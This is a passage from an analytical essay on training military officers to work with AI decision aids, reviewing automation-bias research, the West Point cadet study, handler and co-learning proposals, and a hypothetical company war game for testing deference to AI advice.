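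Wilcox and Metcalf also want instructors to make models fail in front of officers before anyone uses the models in real planning. This proposal has better evidence. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although they still neglected some checks.

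Teaching people about automation bias can also help, but only with one of the two kinds of error it causes. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that such training made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid, but no better at noticing events the aid had failed to report. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second officer may achieve little.

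Practising together may also matter more than knowing a machine's weaknesses. Craig Johnson and colleagues (2023) gave 30 teams different training before they flew a simulated drone. Each team had two ordinary participants and a researcher posing as an autonomous agent. Teams that had practised passing information at the right moment photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Training that stressed the agent's shortcomings kept teams' trust in it steadier, but those teams performed no better than the comparison group. This fits King's view that soldiers become a unit through drill.

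None of these experiments tested soldiers over months, and none measured cohesion. Eduardo Salas and colleagues pooled studies of team training in 2008 and found moderate improvements in performance and in members' attitudes, but those teams were all human. No controlled trial appears to have tested whether training with robots changes the bonds between soldiers.

Wilcox and Metcalf's most useful advice on a commander's standing is that the officer who briefs a plan must understand it and take responsibility for the consequences. Staff who feel they are losing their understanding of it should stop and work without the machine. A commander could test the officer's understanding by asking for the briefing with the screen switched off.

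### Practising with the system switched off

Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, argues that armies should train forces both to use AI and to operate without it, just as they kept teaching soldiers to use a map and compass after satellite navigation arrived. AI in a headquarters needs a network, data, computing power and electricity, and an enemy will try to cut all of them early.

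Such exercises address lost practice, and research on pilots suggests which skills to practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom used them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

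If officers are similar, they would do better to practise judging which of two conflicting reports to believe, or where an enemy company could be by dark, than to spend an afternoon drawing overlays by hand, which will not preserve much judgement. Senior officers need to take part too, because a lieutenant gets no practice in deciding alone if the brigade commander restores the communications link, or sends a runner with instructions, whenever the platoon hesitates.

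### Whether West Point's education explains its cadets' results

The most widely reported evidence that education works is Kahn and colleagues' finding that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as comparable civilians. Kahn and colleagues compared existing cadets with people who had never attended the academy, and trained neither group. They acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference, but Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the finding as a result about training.

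Education is a plausible explanation. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and its theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on a short test of AI knowledge. They also expect to use AI systems one day in situations where a mistake could kill someone.

However, the study's statistics do not show that learning about AI protected anyone. When Kahn and colleagues modelled who followed wrong advice, they included an index of each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. Higher scores were associated with very slightly more mistakes, but the estimated effect (0.069, with a standard error of 0.116) was indistinguishable from zero. The index is crude, and the academy may teach useful habits that it does not measure, such as checking a report before acting on it.

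Selection could explain part of the gap between the cadets and the civilians. West Point rejects most applicants, and fewer than half of the cadets invited to the experiment completed it. Careful people may be more likely both to get in and to volunteer. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft during practice, were more likely to have studied science and engineering (59 percent against 36 percent), and took the test three years after the civilians.

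Testing cadets before and after training would help but would not isolate its effect, because cadets who repeated the task a year later would also be older and would have used more chatbots. Instructors on the compulsory course from which the researchers recruited could randomly assign half of the classes to study AI errors before the aircraft task and the rest to study them afterwards. Any difference between the two groups on the task larger than expected by chance would then be due to the teaching.

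Even a good result with cadets might not apply to the rest of the army. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A sergeant who gets two days on a new targeting program has much less training than a cadet who has spent years at an academy.

### Handlers and their machines

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks soldiers could come to know opaque AI systems much as a dog handler knows a dog. The dog handler cannot explain how the dog makes decisions, but learns from long acquaintance when it is likely to misbehave. An AI system's handler would start working with it while engineers were still training it, learn what data they used, and try to trick or break it. On operations, the handler would hold the system back in conditions that had caused it problems before. Afterwards,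 the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

The proposal is meant to address diffused responsibility and badly calibrated trust. An officer gives orders to the handler, and the handler is responsible for what the machine does. A corporal may then have to tell a captain that the machine is unfit for the job. Armies can accept this, since a patrol leader already takes a dog handler's word that the dog is too tired to search.

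Wood relies heavily on handlers' "gut feelings". Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can trust such intuition only in fairly regular surroundings where they have had the chance to learn from their mistakes. A handler may get both conditions on a training area, but neither is certain in a new war. Wood accepts that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a novel environment.

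Machines also differ from dogs. One fault can spread through a whole network of machines, as Wood points out, and a supplier can replace their software overnight, while a dog keeps roughly the same temperament. Soldiers' attachment to machines is another difficulty. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One suggested solution is to pair the handler with the software, which can move to another vehicle when the first is destroyed.

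Nobody has tested Wood's concept on a military unit. Its effect on cohesion would probably depend on who the handler works with day to day. A handler who trains with engineers for months and then joins a platoon for one operation may know the machine well but barely know the soldiers.

### Learning from each other

In co-learning, the machine also adapts to the soldiers while they learn about it. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a computer model of this process. The model tracks human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness of the situation, trust, the operator's mental workload and the authority people delegate to the AI.

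The rule for delegated authority is:

rate of change = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

In one example, a planner and an AI weigh a cyber-attack on air defences against the harm it might do to a city's hospitals and shipping. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. Trust adds 0.18 to the initial rate, shared awareness adds 0.0875 and uncertainty subtracts 0.0875, so the rate is 0.18 and the AI gains authority. For about half an hour both partners improve. Trust then collapses, the AI loses its authority, and the attack passes the legal test for only 44 percent of the planning period.

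Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective because it behaves as expected from military doctrine. But they wrote those expectations into the equations, so the simulation cannot show that real soldiers would behave this way. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Karel van den Bosch and colleagues in which people worked with a robot in a simulated search and rescue. Structured co-learning helped people understand their partner, but that understanding did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

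A machine that adapts to one squad could also cause problems for a company commander. If it has learned one sergeant's habits, the next sergeant may find it unpredictable, and the army would have to retest it whenever its behavior changed much.

### Teaching officers to direct AI agents

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that officers should treat AI agents as subordinates. They should learn what each agent can do, give it a purpose and limits, and remain responsible for the risk. Nichols has done this as a hobby since 2023, using dozens of agents to find underpriced AI hardware. Failure in that setting means missing a bargain, so the experience cannot show that the method works in war.

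Nichols recommends looking at an agent's record on particular tasks, because overall scores hide unexpected gaps in its abilities. This seems a sensible way to teach officers about agents' limits. In published test results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who had seen only the first result might assign the agent the second task without checking whether it could do it.

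Directing agents gives officers good practice in stating their intent, because vague instructions soon produce strange results. But an officer who learned command mainly this way would miss much of what makes subordinates willing to follow, since agents do not resent orders, get frightened or wonder whether their captain will stand by them.

There is also no settled view of what machine subordinates should be like. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* reports a survey by researchers at the company Sonalysts of 12 of its employees with military backgrounds and experience of command and control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the respondents gave a mean rating of 4.25 to the statement that autonomous teammates must be able to keep to a chain of command. Ten agreed, one was neutral and one disagreed.

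The questions concerned a simulated environment for research, so designers can use the score to decide what to build, but it does not show that machines that respect a chain of command protect an officer's authority. Respondents agreed even more strongly, at 4.50, that the machine must accept guidance from its teammates, human or not. This requirement can conflict with respecting the chain of command. If a private redirects the platoon's robot and it obeys, it has accepted a teammate's guidance but may have bypassed the lieutenant.

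Eight of the 12 respondents disagreed that people and machines should have interchangeable roles, and the average rating for that statement was 2.50. All 12 worked for one company and few had used autonomous systems, so their answers are only a starting point for designing such training.

### An illustrative company war game

The following hypothetical war game would test both of the risks that Galliott and Wyatt asked about, and it could be run without robots.

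Ten people play a company's leaders: a captain, three lieutenants, three platoon sergeants, a sergeant major, a fire support officer and a robot operator. Instructors play battalion headquarters and the enemy. Another instructor sits out of sight and plays the AI from a script. The company has three hours to get a column of ambulances through a town.

In one possible exercise, an AI gives a captain ten recommendations, eight of them sound. One of the bad ones is to fire on a warehouse listed as an ammunition store, but a sergeant's briefing card includes a patrol report that families moved in last week. Later the AI correctly warns that a street is mined, while another sergeant has an outdated report that it is clear. A captain who always sides with the AI or always sides with the sergeants will therefore fail.

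| Event | Problem it tests | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends firing on the warehouse | Deference | Who objects, whether the captain asks for the patrol report, and the decision |
| A sergeant disputes the correct warning about mines | The captain's standing | The reasons the captain gives, and how the sergeant carries out the order |
| The data link fails for 40 minutes just after a bridge collapses | Lost practice and reliance on higher headquarters | How long each lieutenant waits, and whether the action serves the captain's intent |
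| Battalion demands faster decisions | Time pressure | How many recommendations anyone checks |

Before and after the game, each player privately rates how much they would rely on each of the other nine under fire, which gives 90 ratings each time. Players answer a separate question about the machine. They also say whose decisions they thought they were carrying out and whether they would serve under this captain. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) suggests further questions, such as whether a system reduces mental workload and whether it fails gracefully or catastrophically.

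Some groups should receive the same ten recommendations from a human staff officer, so that the organisers can tell whether players deferred to a machine or just to confident advice. To test training, the organisers would also randomly assign groups to take a course before or after the game.

A war game comparing trained and untrained players would need many groups. Suppose nine of 12 untrained groups fire on the warehouse and only four of 12 trained groups do. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Even this test would require 240 players across the 24 groups. To measure cohesion, the same companies should answer the questions again after several months of field training, with some companies training with robots and others without them.

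### Overconfidence and orders that leave no time

A little training could make deference to AI worse. The civilians in the West Point comparison came from an international experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). In its full sample, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A two-day course might therefore take an officer from excessive caution to excessive trust. The experiment did not test this directly, because it compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

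Exercises can also teach officers to trust a system too much. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional crisis in which an officer hesitates over an AI's advice to open fire, and a newly arrived colleague remarks that the system "was almost always right during training events." Instructors can reduce this danger by including realistic failures in exercises, and by testing whether officers accept good advice and reject bad advice instead of asking how confident they feel.

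Training helps less when orders leave no time to apply it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building. Suppose a course has taught the targeting officer four signs of a mistaken target, and checking them takes three minutes. At 80 decisions an hour, the officer has an average of 45 seconds for each, so the course only makes the officer more aware of which checks are being skipped.

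Lacey (2026) predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* that once AI matches people at every cognitive task, any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. Yet Lacey also thinks officers will need a deeper understanding of war than ever. If the prediction is right, teaching officers to review individual AI recommendations will soon be of little use. Their influence will then depend on the purposes and limits they set before the fighting starts, and long professional education would prepare them for that better than a course on the software.

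For now, people decide how fast a headquarters must work, and they can be trained too. In a version of the company game for colonels and generals, the senior player would set the number of strikes required each hour. Afterwards, the umpire would show that player how many planted errors got through at that pace.
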